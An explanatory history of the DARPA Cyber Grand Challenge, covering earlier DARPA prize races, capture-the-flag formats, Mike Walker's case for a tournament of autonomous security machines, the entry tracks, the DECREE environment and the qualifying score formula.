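# The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge: its origins, its design and Mike Walker's role

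## The vehicle races and hacking contests that came before

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a prize contest in which computers searched software for security flaws, proved the flaws were real and repaired them without human help. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the contest in October 2013 and opened it in June 2014. It ended on 4 August 2016 with a live final in Las Vegas, where seven machines competed for nearly $4 million in prizes (DARPA, 2016). The format came from the prize contests DARPA had run for robots since 2004 and from capture the flag, a game hackers had played against one another since the 1990s.

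### DARPA's prize contests

A government agency that wants research done usually chooses researchers from their proposals and pays them through a grant or contract, whether or not the work succeeds. With a prize, the agency publishes a goal and rules, anyone eligible may try, and it pays only those who reach the goal. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) gives the usual case for prizes, which is that low barriers attract people who would never bid for a government contract and that the contestants carry the risk of failure. Experts cited there see prizes as a complement to grants and contracts, not a replacement, and evaluators have systematically studied only a few competitions.

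Congress gave DARPA the power to award cash prizes in 1999. The statute, 10 U.S.C. 2374a, capped the prizes at $10 million a year and required a senior Pentagon official to approve any competition paying more than $1 million. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that it had settled on driverless ground vehicles in 2003. The choice supported Congress's goal of making one-third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

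The first race took place in the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004. Fifteen vehicles set out on a 142-mile route, and the fastest to complete it in under ten hours would win $1 million. None finished. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went farthest, covering a little over seven miles. One vehicle crashed into a fence and some never moved. DARPA announced a second race the next day, according to the agency's tenth-anniversary account (DARPA, 2014).

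Applications rose from 106 to 195 for the 2005 race. DARPA staff watched videos of the vehicles, visited 118 teams, invited 43 to an eight-day qualifying event at a California speedway and chose 23 to race. The organisers kept the exact route secret until two hours before each team's start, so nobody could tune a vehicle to it in advance. On 8 October, Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the $2 million prize by driving the 132 miles in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes faster than the runner-up. Four vehicles finished within the ten-hour limit, and a fifth finished the next day.

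DARPA credited the competition with this progress, from 5 per cent of a desert course to the whole of one within 19 months. That is plausible, though the two routes differed and nobody ran a contract-funded programme alongside for comparison. According to the same report, all the vehicles were mechanically able to finish, so the race was "in large measure a software race". DARPA spent about $7.8 million on staging the event, in addition to the $2 million prize. The teams paid their own development costs, and the rules forbade them to charge any expenses to a government contract.

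DARPA dropped that last principle for the third race. The Urban Challenge of November 2007 required vehicles to drive 60 miles through a mock city in under six hours, merging into moving traffic and obeying traffic law. DARPA (2006) announced two ways to enter. A team could submit a proposal and, if selected, receive up to $1 million for development in exchange for giving the government limited rights to the technology. Any other team, including one whose proposal had been rejected, could enter at its own expense and would receive $50,000 for reaching the qualifying event and $100,000 for passing it. From the qualifying event onward, both groups faced the same tests and competed for the same prizes. Shuldiner (2006), in *DARPA Readies New Robot-Vehicle Challenge*, counted 11 funded teams and 78 other applicants.

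DARPA's legal authority to award cash prizes was due to lapse on 30 September 2007, five weeks before the race, and Congress voted not to extend it, according to *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, a notice from PAVE, a self-funded Princeton University team. PAVE expected the winners to get ceremonial trophies, but the cash prizes were back by race day. Of 35 semifinalists, 11 reached the final and six completed the course. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million, Stanford $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). All three winners, and five of the six finishers, had taken DARPA's development money. The money may have helped them, or DARPA may have picked teams that were already the strongest.

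The Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2012 to 2015, took the mixture of funded and self-funded entrants further. Its subject was disaster response, with the Fukushima nuclear accident as a recent example. A robot had to do jobs such as driving a utility vehicle, crossing rubble, opening a door and closing a valve. Unlike the driverless cars, it could have a human operator supervising it over a radio link, which DARPA might deliberately make worse. The original solicitation, DARPA (2012), set out four tracks:

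| Track | What the team built | DARPA's support at the start | Teams expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Robot and software | Up to $3 million each | Up to 5 |
| B | Software only | Up to $375,000 each | Up to 12 |
| C | Software only | Cloud computing time, no money | Up to 100 |
| D | Robot and software | None | Unknown |

Teams that began at their own expense could still earn funding. After a first contest in simulation, up to six of the best software teams from Tracks B and C would each receive a robot to work with and up to $750,000. Up to eight top performers in the first physical contest would then get up to $1 million each. The planned payments totalled $34 million, of which the prize was $2 million, so by this point the contest was mostly a research programme.

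Even so, open entry proved worthwhile. Twenty-five teams qualified for the final in Pomona, California, in June 2015, and DARPA paid $3.5 million to the top three. Three robots completed all eight tasks. The fastest, which took 44 minutes 28 seconds, came from KAIST, a South Korean university whose team had entered on Track D without DARPA funding.

In all these events the entrants raced against a course and a clock. The Spectrum Challenge, a smaller contest held in 2013 and 2014, set teams directly against each other. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Implementation of Federal Prize Authority* (2014) describes how teams programmed identical radios to send a file. In one of the two tournaments, two teams transmitted at the same time, and each had to get through the other's interference. Ninety-four teams registered to compete for a share of $150,000. According to the report,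 ordinary contracts and grants could not have produced this competition, since most of the entrants had never worked with the Department of Defense.

DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge while the Robotics Challenge was still under way, and its program manager, Mike Walker, likened it to the vehicle races (DARPA, 2013). Teams could still enter with or without DARPA funding, but a different law authorized the prizes. DARPA's *Announcement of Competition Under the America COMPETES Act* (2013) placed the contest under 15 U.S.C. 3719, which Congress created in 2010 to let the head of any federal agency run prize competitions, with common rules on liability, intellectual property and judging.

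### Capture the flag

An official at a desert race can see whether a car has crossed the finish line. Software security has no equivalent, because nobody can inspect a large program and certify that no flaw remains. The practical test of a defence is therefore whether somebody can get past it, and hackers had long since turned that test into a game.

The first widely known capture-the-flag contest took place in 1996 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. In the early years, players mostly attacked deliberately weak programs on a shared system. In later contests, each team defended its own copies of the programs while attacking its rivals' copies, a format called attack-defence. In the other common format, named after the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, teams solve separate puzzles set by the organisers and don't attack each other's systems. DARPA borrowed from both formats for the Cyber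 Grand Challenge. *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), by Legitimate Business Syndicate, the group then running DEF CON's contest, compares the 2015 qualifying event to the quiz format and the 2016 final to attack-defence.

A small example shows what the players are looking for. Suppose a network program asks visitors for a name. Its author set aside 16 bytes of memory for the name, one byte per letter, but forgot to check the length. If a visitor sends 40 letters, the program fills the 16 bytes and keeps copying into the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instructions it should run next. Random letters there will probably crash the program, but an attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to take control of it. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to crash a program, control it or read its data. A patch removes or blocks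 the vulnerability, here perhaps with a single line that ignores everything after the sixteenth letter.

A reviewer might spot the mistake in a minute in source code, the readable text that programmers write. But contestants often get only the binary, the compiled form that a computer runs. It is a long sequence of machine instructions in which the label "name" may no longer appear and nothing plainly marks where the 16 bytes end. Players have to work out what the program does from these instructions, which is called reverse engineering.

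Software can do some of this work through methods called program analysis. One crude method is fuzzing. A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. It would find the greeting flaw almost at once, because any sufficiently long name triggers the flaw. But if the program asked for a name only after receiving one particular four-byte code, a fuzzer that guesses blindly would probably take a very long time to get that far, because four bytes can take 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different values.

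Symbolic execution gets past that obstacle by treating the input as a set of unknowns, as in algebra. The analysis tool follows the program's instructions and records the condition attached to each branch. To reach the flaw here, the first four bytes must equal the code and the name must be longer than 16 bytes. A second program, called a constraint solver, then works out an input that satisfies both conditions. The method's weakness is that each yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths to follow, so 30 branches in a row can produce more than a billion. Fuzzing copes better with large numbers of paths, and symbolic execution with checks that require a specific value, so it makes sense to combine them. In the 2014 version of the contest rules, DARPA (2014) listed both among the technologies that could so far only assist human analysts. That spring, the agency said it hoped to unite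 experts in program analysis with the people who played capture the flag.

The greeting program could be one of the programs used in an attack-defence contest. Details vary between events, but typically every team has a server running the same programs with the same hidden flaws. At the start of a round, the organisers' scoring software places a new flag, a secret string of characters, on each server, where the greeting program can read it but an outsider should not be able to. A team that has found the missing length check can write an exploit, an input that overruns the 16 bytes and makes the program reveal the flag, and send it to every rival. The team earns points for each stolen flag it submits to the scoring system, and the victim often loses points.

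Meanwhile the attacking team hurries to patch its own copy, since others may be close to finding the same flaw. Its attack can also reveal the flaw. Teams commonly record the traffic that reaches their servers, so a victim may be able to work out the flaw, fix it, and use the exploit against everyone else. The next round has new flags, and a team that still has not patched loses again.

With only these rules, the best defence would be to unplug the server. The scoring software therefore also connects to every program in every round, as an ordinary user would. It sends a name, waits for the greeting and checks that the reply is right. A team whose program is silent, slow or wrong loses points, whether or not anyone has attacked it. The check also catches clumsy patches. A team that refused all names longer than ten letters would stop the attack but fail the check when the software sent a name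 such as "Maximiliano". Organisers try to make these checks look like other traffic, because otherwise a team could admit the checker and block everyone else. DARPA adopted the principle in its own rules, which listed "Autonomous Service Resiliency", a machine's ability to keep its programs available and working, as one of the areas to be scored.

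## Mike Walker's case for a tournament of machines, 2013

Before Mike Walker joined DARPA as a program manager in January 2013, he had spent years breaking into computer systems professionally and playing capture the flag. The speaker's biography for *Machine vs. Machine*, a talk he gave in 2015, lists earlier jobs as a security software developer, an enterprise security architect and the leader of a research lab. He also worked on red teams, which find weaknesses in a client's systems by attacking them with permission. He helped develop a vulnerability scanner on one team and tested American financial and energy infrastructure on others. He had already served on a red team for a DARPA project called SAFER, where he found flaws in prototype communications technology.

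Walker had written challenges for the DEF CON capture-the-flag contest, competed in and helped lead teams at the top international level, and mentored a high-school capture-the-flag club.

DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge on 22 October 2013, with prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. DARPA compared the goal to a "check engine" light for computers that could also repair the engine. Walker said that people at the time needed days to patch a newly discovered flaw and that machines might do it in seconds. Dan Kaufman, who directed the DARPA office in charge, made the more modest claim that automation had to be developed to "assist" security analysts. The rules followed Walker's idea and banned human help during the events.

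Walker set out his reasoning in slides dated 14 November 2013, which DARPA published for prospective competitors. The slides were titled "Could a purpose built supercomputer play DEF CON Capture the Flag?", and he asked the same question at a hacker convention two months later in *Introducing DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* (2014).

### Too few experts, and tools that needed them

The case began with how slowly human defenders worked. The US military and its suppliers run much the same commercial software as everyone else, and people keep finding flaws in it. In its rules, DARPA called manual analysis "an artisan process" in which a skilled analyst often spent weeks or months on one problem. The automatic defences of the time still depended on those analysts. An intrusion detector, for example, compares network traffic with signatures, descriptions of attacks that a person has already studied,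 so it may miss an attack on a flaw that nobody has analysed. DARPA's programme page, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, adds that a bug report can set off a race between attackers and the people who must write, test and distribute the patch.

By 2016 Walker had more precise figures. He told reporters that intruders could use an unknown flaw for an average of 312 days before it was discovered, and that software vendors then took a median of 24 days to patch it, according to Pellerin, a writer for the Defense Department's news service. An average and a median can't strictly be added, but the figures suggest a total delay of about eleven months. More than nine-tenths of that time passes before defenders know the flaw exists. To save much time, a machine would therefore have to find flaws as well as patch them.

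An average like this can include only flaws that somebody eventually found. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years, until spring 2014, according to DARPA's *Top Teams’ Automated Cybersecurity Systems Preparing for Final Face-off* (2016). By then it had left an estimated half a million secure servers open to theft.

Walker thought the technology was ready for an attempt. On a press call on 6 December 2013, he described program analysis as "on the verge of a breakthrough", according to InformationWeek's *DARPA Cyber Defense Challenge*. In *Cyber Grand Challenge Aims to Create Computing Revolution*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, he cited Microsoft's SAGE and Carnegie Mellon University's Mayhem as examples. Both tools used symbolic execution to search programs for flaws. The article says they also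 repaired software, which is hard to reconcile with Walker's remark there that the prototypes the contest called for "don't exist".

One of the DARPA slides shows a human player's work as a flow chart. The player runs a binary through fuzzing, symbolic execution and constraint solving, records the paths explored, and decides which results to pursue. This work produces scanners that detect a flaw, guards that protect the program and signatures that recognise attacks. Another slide fills in the chart with tools that existed in 2013, which were a mix of commercial products, research projects and academic papers. People still had to choose among these tools and carry the results from one to the next. Walker wanted competitors to build all of it into a cyber reasoning system, DARPA's name for a machine that finds flaws, proves them and writes defences with no human help.

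### Naming a winner without certifying security

A referee judging such machines directly would have to know whether each repaired program was secure and, if not, how insecure. Walker listed both questions under the heading "Turing, Rice, & Undecidable Problems". A question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write a procedure to decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. If a perfect checker existed, it could take any program and its input and determine whether the program would stop. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if the checker's result is that the program stops, and stops if the result is that the program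 runs forever. When Contrary is given its own text, the checker's result is therefore wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result in 1953. It covers every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Security is such a property. Any program can be run in a sealed-off part of memory, with a final instruction added that reveals a password once the program has stopped. The combined program leaks the password only if the original program stops, so a perfect leak detector could also determine whether any program stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

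The theorems rule out less than the slide might suggest. They show that no single method can be right about all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. It is easy to show that the greeting program is safe from overlong names once it ignores everything after the sixteenth letter. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, met its formal specification. A tool can also be useful if it sometimes gives up or raises a false alarm, and a single input that crashes a program is enough to show that the program has a flaw. The theorems also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, which a machine could in principle check one by one, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² of them, far too many to check in practice.

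Walker's difficulty was still real in practice. DARPA's authors would know about the flaws they planted in the test programs, but they might leave others by accident, and a machine's patch could introduce a new one. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who were members of the team that designed the scoring, call security "a relative, not absolute metric" because no technique can list every exploitable flaw in a program. They also expected far too many submissions for human judges to assess.

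Walker's solution was consensus evaluation, which means judging a defence by whether competitors can break it. The DARPA slides illustrate it with TopCoder, an online contest in which entrants write programs and then try to break one another's with awkward inputs. The sample code is a binary search, a textbook method for finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Programmers trusted the usual version for decades, but it fails on extremely long lists because it finds the midpoint by adding two positions together, and the sum can exceed the largest number the program can store. Most people who read the code missed the mistake, but testing it on a long enough list would have exposed it.

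In its published answers to competitors' questions, DARPA declined to formally define a software flaw. It counted a flaw as proven when an input sent over the network produced an effect that the referee's instruments could detect. In the final, DARPA would also give every machine a copy of its rivals' repaired programs and network filters. It called this "Shannon's Maxim", after the mathematician Claude Shannon's advice to assume that the enemy knows the system. A patch that worked only while attackers were unaware of it would probably not last long under this rule. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which then ran DEF CON's contest, called consensus evaluation "a massive new development" for capture the flag.

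However, the results depend on who is competing. A careless patch survives if no rival is good enough to break it, but it might fail at once against stronger rivals. Consensus evaluation can therefore rank the machines without showing that even the best one is secure.

### Real skills on artificial software

Capture-the-flag contests already produced suitable programs. Organisers write small network services, use them for one event and discard them, so players cannot prepare by studying them. Walker's phrase for this was "Authentic Skills, Synthetic Software". His example in the DARPA slides was a program from the hardest level of DEF CON's 2007 qualifying round. It used a lock to stop two parts of the program from changing the same memory at once. Under a hidden condition the lock opened, and input that arrived at exactly the right moment could then corrupt the memory. The program was artificial,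 but finding its flaw took the same skills as finding one in real software.

Artificial programs also made it easier to test a machine's powers of analysis. With real software, a team could fill its machine with facts about Windows and common internet protocols, and the organisers would then struggle to tell whether the machine had analysed a program or relied on those facts. According to InformationWeek, Walker told reporters that he wanted a measurement "not polluted" in this way. If the programs and protocols were new to everyone, a good score would have to come from the machine's ability to adapt.

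Success on small invented programs may not carry over to a web browser with millions of lines of code, and Walker didn't promise that it would. He expected the contest to yield lessons and ideas, and he pointed out that the robot vehicles of 2004 had not been ready for the highway either. He described the contest to AFCEA as high-risk research that could fail entirely.

### The chess precedent

The slides then turn to computer chess, where people had once asked whether a machine could compete with grandmasters. The first all-computer tournament took place in 1970, when programs were far below expert level. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997. Walker's chart of chess ratings labels the years from 1970 to 1977 an "innovation explosion" and lists techniques from the period. One was iterative deepening, in which a program searches one move ahead,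 then two, then three, until its time runs out. Another was the opening book, a stored collection of good first moves.

In 1977 a program beat a grandmaster, Michael Stean, though in a speed game. The final chess slide quotes Monroe Newborn, an organiser of computer chess, as saying that grandmasters used to come to the machines' tournaments to laugh, now came to watch, and would soon come to learn.

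Walker argued that weak machines improve faster if they play against each other. A machine entered in the 2013 DEF CON contest would probably have lost to every team, and its designers would have had trouble telling whether a new version was better than the last. Walker later wrote that the first machines would be unable to compete meaningfully with expert analysts, and that the Grand Challenge would give them "a league of their own".

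The chart shows progress during the years of the tournaments, but not how much of it the tournaments caused, since computers also became much faster in those years. At least one of the listed techniques, storing already evaluated positions in hash tables, goes back to Mac Hack VI, a 1967 program. Tournaments may have helped most by showing everyone which methods won.

Chess was a closer model for measuring security than the vehicle races that DARPA cited in its announcement. A car's result doesn't depend on how the other cars do. A chess program is rated by its results against other players, because nobody can measure how far it is from perfect play. Consensus evaluation rates a defence in much the same way, by its results against attackers. But any spectator who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, while a successful attack on software may leave no visible sign. A server that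 shows no sign of attack may also have a flaw that nobody has found yet. DARPA would need a referee that could detect attacks reliably, as well as competitors strong enough to make them.

### Early objections

Michael Davis, chief technology officer of the security company CounterTack, criticised the contest in a statement to Lemos (2013), published in *DARPA Announces Grand Challenge for Automated Cyber-Defense*. He said DARPA was missing "the largest part of the problem: the attacker". He expected people to keep inventing ways into a network that the machines might not detect, so he wanted research on spotting bad behaviour inside systems.

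The tournament format addresses part of this. Walker wanted machines that could handle flaws nobody had seen before, and every machine would face attacks from rivals that were also looking for new flaws. But those rivals would be machines, confined to the contest's rules. The contest didn't test defences against intruders who don't need a software flaw, such as one who tricks an employee into giving up a password.

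Lemos also reported that three weeks before DARPA's announcement, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford had complained of no measurable progress on any of the four grand challenges in security that research bodies had set a decade earlier. One of these was to stop epidemics of worms and viruses. Spafford blamed economics and a poor understanding of good security. If he was right, better repair machines would help only if they also made security cheap enough for companies to adopt.

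Others worried that technical progress would overtake the contest during its three-year build-up. Walker replied, according to AFCEA, that the schedule was already highly compressed and that many of the necessary capabilities existed only as laboratory demonstrations. The worry was fair, because he had claimed that a breakthrough was imminent, and a field that close to one might get there without DARPA. But Walker's answer concerned the harder task of combining the separate techniques in one machine that worked unaided.

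The most serious objection was about misuse, since a machine that proves flaws in its rivals' programs does much of an attacker's work. Walker gave two replies in July 2016, according to MIT Technology Review's *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker*. He said it was unclear whether techniques developed for the contest would work on real software. He also argued that if everyone had the technology, defenders would already have patched the flaws that an attacker could find with it. The two replies are in tension, because tools that failed on real software would not help defenders either.

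The second reply also depends on defenders being able to get the tools. The magazine reported that teams had to release all their code as open source, but DARPA's 2014 rules suggest otherwise. DARPA claimed no rights to the software of self-funded teams. It did promise to publish the output of the machines in the final, including their patched programs.

On the day of the final, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, raised a further difficulty with relying on patches. Many cheap connected devices cannot receive updates, and manufacturers stop supporting others while people still use them. Sophisticated attackers mostly ignored such devices, because finding a flaw in an unpopular thermostat might take days or weeks and gain them little. An automatic tool would save them most of that time. EFF imagined a worm that discovered new flaws as it spread.

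EFF still considered the contest itself safe, because anyone who wanted to use the tools on ordinary software would first have to modify them significantly. It opposed halting the research but asked researchers to meet and agree on precautions, as geneticists had done in 1975.

### Who did what

Walker made the argument in the slides and managed the programme through to the awards in 2016. *Mike Walker*, a staff profile from his later employer, Microsoft Research, credits him with leading it. It is less certain that he alone thought of the contest. DARPA announced it nine months after he arrived, which fits the idea that he brought it with him, but the account of its origin comes mainly from him and DARPA, much of it in material meant to recruit competitors or brief the press.

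Kaufman's Information Innovation Office oversaw the contest, and he appeared with Walker on the television programme *60 Minutes* to explain it. Arati Prabhakar, the director of DARPA, and Walker congratulated the winners at the awards ceremony, according to DARPA (2016). Both directors presumably had a say in whether the programme went ahead and how much it could spend, while Walker made the technical case for it in public.

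The infrastructure team that turned Walker's case into a working contest included Chris Eagle of the Naval Postgraduate School, who had helped run DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest, and researchers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Price and colleagues, including Eagle, write that the team had to build an arena that was realistic but separate from real systems, and they explain how it devised the scoring. *CGC Monitor* (Thompson and Vidas, 2018) describes the system the organisers used for vetting. Michael Thompson also co-wrote the scoring article, and he and Timothy Vidas had each worked on the contest for about three years.

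## Entry tracks, test software and qualifying rules, 2013–2014

DARPA opened the contest on 3 June 2014 with 35 registered teams. On the same day it announced an agreement to hold the 2016 final alongside DEF CON, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams* (2014). It also released DECREE, an operating environment built to run all contest software. By then it had decided who could enter and how it would score the qualifying event, an online test planned for June 2015.

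### Two ways to enter

Like the Urban Challenge, the contest had a funded and a self-funded track. DARPA's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2013) invited proposals for the funded Proposal Track. DARPA chose five companies (ForAllSecure, GrammaTech, Lekkertech, SIFT and Trail of Bits), the research institute SRI and the University of California, Berkeley. In *Dear DARPA* (2014), Trail of Bits said it was proud to have one of only seven accepted proposals. Most of the 35 teams entered on the self-funded Open Track, which charged no fee.

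| | Proposal Track | Open Track |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | DARPA chose teams from written proposals | Any eligible team could apply |
| Money before the final | $750,000 for each of two 12-month phases | Nothing until a $750,000 prize for reaching the final |
| Rights to the software | Government purpose rights | DARPA claimed none |
| Eligibility | The contest rules plus the solicitation's own conditions | The entrant had to be a US citizen, permanent resident or US organisation |
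| Deadline | Before the June 2014 launch | 2 November 2014 for the first part of the application, 26 February 2015 for the second |

Government purpose rights let the government and its contractors use the funded software for government work, while the team can still sell it commercially. A company with valuable code might still have preferred not to grant these rights. Pellerin describes the Open Track as a route for people who wanted to enter their own intellectual property.

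The entrant, meaning the person or organisation that would collect any prize, had to be American, but team members could come from almost any country. DARPA told a foreign competitor who asked that setting up a US company to act as the entrant would satisfy the rules. Federal agencies, DARPA employees and members of those employees' households could not enter. An organisation could not enter one team on each track.

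DARPA first set the Open Track deadline for launch day, then moved it to November. The 18 November version of DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) gave teams until February to submit the second part of the application, though latecomers missed the first of two optional practice events.

A Proposal Track team that reached the final would receive $1.5 million before any final prize, and an Open Track team $750,000. Both could then win $2 million for first place, $1 million for second or $750,000 for third. The totals work out as follows:

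| Result | Proposal Track | Open Track |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated at the qualifying event | $750,000 | $0 |
| Finalist without a prize | $1.5 million | $750,000 |
| Third place | $2.25 million | $1.5 million |
| Second place | $2.5 million | $1.75 million |
| First place | $3.5 million | $2.75 million |

The gap is $750,000 in every row, but the timing probably mattered more. A funded team could hire people in 2014, while a self-funded team had to cover its own costs for a year without knowing whether it would be paid. Still, the Open Track was far more generous than the self-funded route into the Urban Challenge, where a team that passed the qualifying event received $150,000. The Open Track was also less risky for DARPA, because it paid only for machines that had already performed well. The first phase of the Proposal Track would cost $5.25 million at the planned rate, whatever the seven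 teams produced.

These sums were only planned, and the rules allowed DARPA to substitute trophies if it ran short of prize money. The rules also required DARPA to rank both tracks by the same technical criteria and scoring, so a funded team had no advantage in points.

### Five skills and no human help

DARPA wanted to reward machines that combined skills that existing tools performed separately. Its rules listed five "Areas of Excellence", which the greeting program with the missing length check illustrates. In Autonomous Analysis, a machine works out from the binary what the program does. In Autonomous Patching, it produces a copy that overlong names cannot harm. In Autonomous Vulnerability Scanning, it constructs an input, such as a 40-letter name, that proves over a network that the flaw exists. Autonomous Service Resiliency requires the repaired copy to still greet visitors properly.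 In Autonomous Network Defense, the machine recognises the attack in network traffic and stops it before it reaches the program. Network defense counted only in the final, because the machines did not share a live network in the qualifying event.

Analysis had no separate term in the scoring formula. DARPA judged it by what the machine produced, so experts didn't have to assess the machine's reasoning. When a competitor asked whether a machine had to isolate and remove each flaw to patch a program, DARPA replied that it imposed no specific requirements on the method. A machine could therefore add general protections to a whole program without locating the flaw. This kept the judging objective, but a good patching score didn't prove that the machine had identified the flaw.

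During both events, DARPA banned human help with reverse engineering, patching or any other reasoning about the programs, because the contest was meant to test whether a machine could do all of that work. Teams that broke the rule faced disqualification.

In spring 2015 a competitor sent DARPA a list of awkward cases in which people might need to help their machines. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) includes the reply. DARPA judged each case by whether the person had learned anything by studying the contest programs. People could reboot a crashed server, start the machine's scripts by hand or split an oversized recording of network traffic into smaller files. They could also correct a misnamed variable in their machine's code, provided they found the mistake by reading that code. A person who examined a contest program in a debugger, found a crash the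 machine had missed and adjusted the machine in response would break the rule. DARPA called such knowledge "fruit of the poisonous tree", a legal term for evidence that comes from an unlawful search.

Enforcement was harder because, in the qualifying event, the machines could stay on the teams' own premises and exchange files with DARPA over the internet, so analysts could have helped without DARPA seeing them. DARPA kept its safeguards secret. It also required prospective finalists to submit a technical paper and then demonstrate their machines to DARPA staff, on programs the staff brought. A team that had relied on hidden analysts would probably have struggled at the demonstration, but a good performance could not prove that nobody had helped earlier.

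### DECREE

DECREE stands for DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment. Programs on an ordinary computer use system calls to request services from the operating system, such as opening a file or sending a message. Linux has several hundred system calls, but DECREE had seven, which let a program stop, obtain memory, release memory, wait for data, receive data, send data and obtain random numbers. A program could not open a file. Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) reports that DECREE also had no shared memory and no threads, which let one program do several things at once.

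This simplicity made the task feasible, which Intel's *Simics Software Automates Cyber Grand Challenge Validation* gives as the reason for the design. A symbolic execution tool needs a description of what each system call does, so on Linux the teams might have spent much of their time describing the operating system. Removing files and threads also made programs repeatable. According to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is DECREE?* (2016), a program given the same starting conditions and inputs would execute the same instructions every time. A referee could therefore rerun an attack and expect the same result.

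In other respects the test programs were ordinary. They used the 32-bit instructions of Intel's x86 processors, so competitors could apply what they already knew about x86 code. DARPA chose x86 to make the contest accessible to as many teams as possible.

No contest program used a known protocol or message format, in keeping with Walker's wish to test analysis rather than stored knowledge. A machine had to work out from the binary what kind of message the program expected.

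DARPA also made DECREE incompatible with all other software, partly for safety. An attack on a contest program would not work against a bank's server, because the server could not run the vulnerable program. But the methods behind such attacks could still be adapted to ordinary software, as EFF later pointed out.

DARPA made the contest easier to enter by choosing a common processor, but harder by using DECREE, an operating environment that nobody else used. *cb-multios*, a later collection of the contest programs modified to run on other systems, notes that most existing analysis tools could not handle the originals. DARPA reduced the difficulty by releasing DECREE, with its source code and sample programs, a year before the qualifying event.

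DARPA released a version of DECREE that ran on top of Linux, but competitors could not safely rely on Linux's quirks. In 2015 one competitor reported a way to use memory without Linux recording it and asked whether this threatened the contest. DARPA answered that DECREE was a specification, which the Linux version merely implemented, and that it did not support such "shenanigans".

Programmers working for DARPA wrote the challenge binaries in C and related languages, which leave programmers to manage much of the memory themselves. They planted memory-corruption flaws, like the one triggered by the overlong name in the greeting program. DARPA published a list of 39 types of flaw, drawn from a standard catalogue, as a starting point. Some challenges consisted of several small connected programs, which allowed programmers to include flaws that depended on timing even though DECREE had no threads.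 The contest covered a large and dangerous family of flaws but left out many others, such as weak passwords.

### The qualifying score

For the qualifying event, DARPA planned to send every team the same set of more than 100 programs. For each one, a machine could return a repaired copy and a proof of vulnerability, an input that made the original program crash in a way typical of corrupted memory. It did not have to take control of the program. DARPA would then calculate a score for each program and add up the results:

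Score = Availability × Security × Evaluation

The designers multiplied the terms so that a machine could not win by excelling at only one of them, according to Price and colleagues.

The Availability score ran from 0 to 1. DARPA would put each repaired program through at least 1,000 tests of its normal functions and measure how much slower or larger it had become. The program would receive one grade for function and another for performance, and the lower grade became its Availability score. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* shows how to calculate the extra running time. If the reference program needs 10 seconds for a set of tests and the repaired one needs 10.8, the overhead is 10.8 ÷ 10 − 1, or 8 per cent.

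A repaired program could use up to 10 per cent more time or memory without penalty. Its file could grow by up to 40 per cent, because file size counted for only a quarter as much. Beyond these limits the grade fell quickly, reaching zero at 100 per cent overhead. Many security products had failed to sell because they slowed computers down, and the penalties reflected that experience. DARPA measured each machine's work against a demanding standard, a version of the program that a human expert had already repaired.

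Security combined two tests of the repaired program. Each author had to supply attacks that exploited the planted flaws. Reference was the fraction of these attacks that the repaired program blocked. Consensus applied the idea of consensus evaluation: it was 1 if no competitor's proof of vulnerability worked against the repaired program, and 0 if even one did. The formula was:

Security = 1 + (Reference + Consensus) ÷ 2

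There was one exception. If the program blocked none of the author's attacks, Security was 0.

Evaluation was 2 if the machine's own proof of vulnerability worked against the original program, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose a machine returns a program that keeps all its functions and runs fast enough, so Availability is 1. The program blocks half of the author's attacks and no competitor breaks it, so Security is 1 + (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or 1.75. The machine also submits a working proof of vulnerability, so Evaluation is 2. The score is 1 × 1.75 × 2 = 3.5, out of a possible 4. If one competitor had broken the program, Security would have been 1.25 and the score 2.5.

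A perfect repair earned 2 points even without a proof, but a proof without a repair earned nothing. The author's attacks all worked on the original program, so an unpatched copy had Reference and Security values of 0, and multiplying by 2 for the proof still gave 0.

The draft formula, which DARPA opened to public comment in December 2013, lacked this exception. Under the draft, a machine would have received at least 1 point for each program it returned unchanged, so a team could have collected more than 100 points by changing nothing. An unpatched program submitted with a working proof would have earned at least 2 points, as many as a perfect repair without a proof. DARPA published the corrected formula on 10 March 2014.

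### Guarding against sham teams

Free entry over the internet also made cheating easier. A dishonest competitor could register several "sock puppet" teams, which would pose as rivals while secretly helping it. The designers were worried enough to test possible scoring rules by trying to cheat them. Price and colleagues say the results shaped the Security formula, and DARPA's FAQ describes four of the schemes the designers considered.

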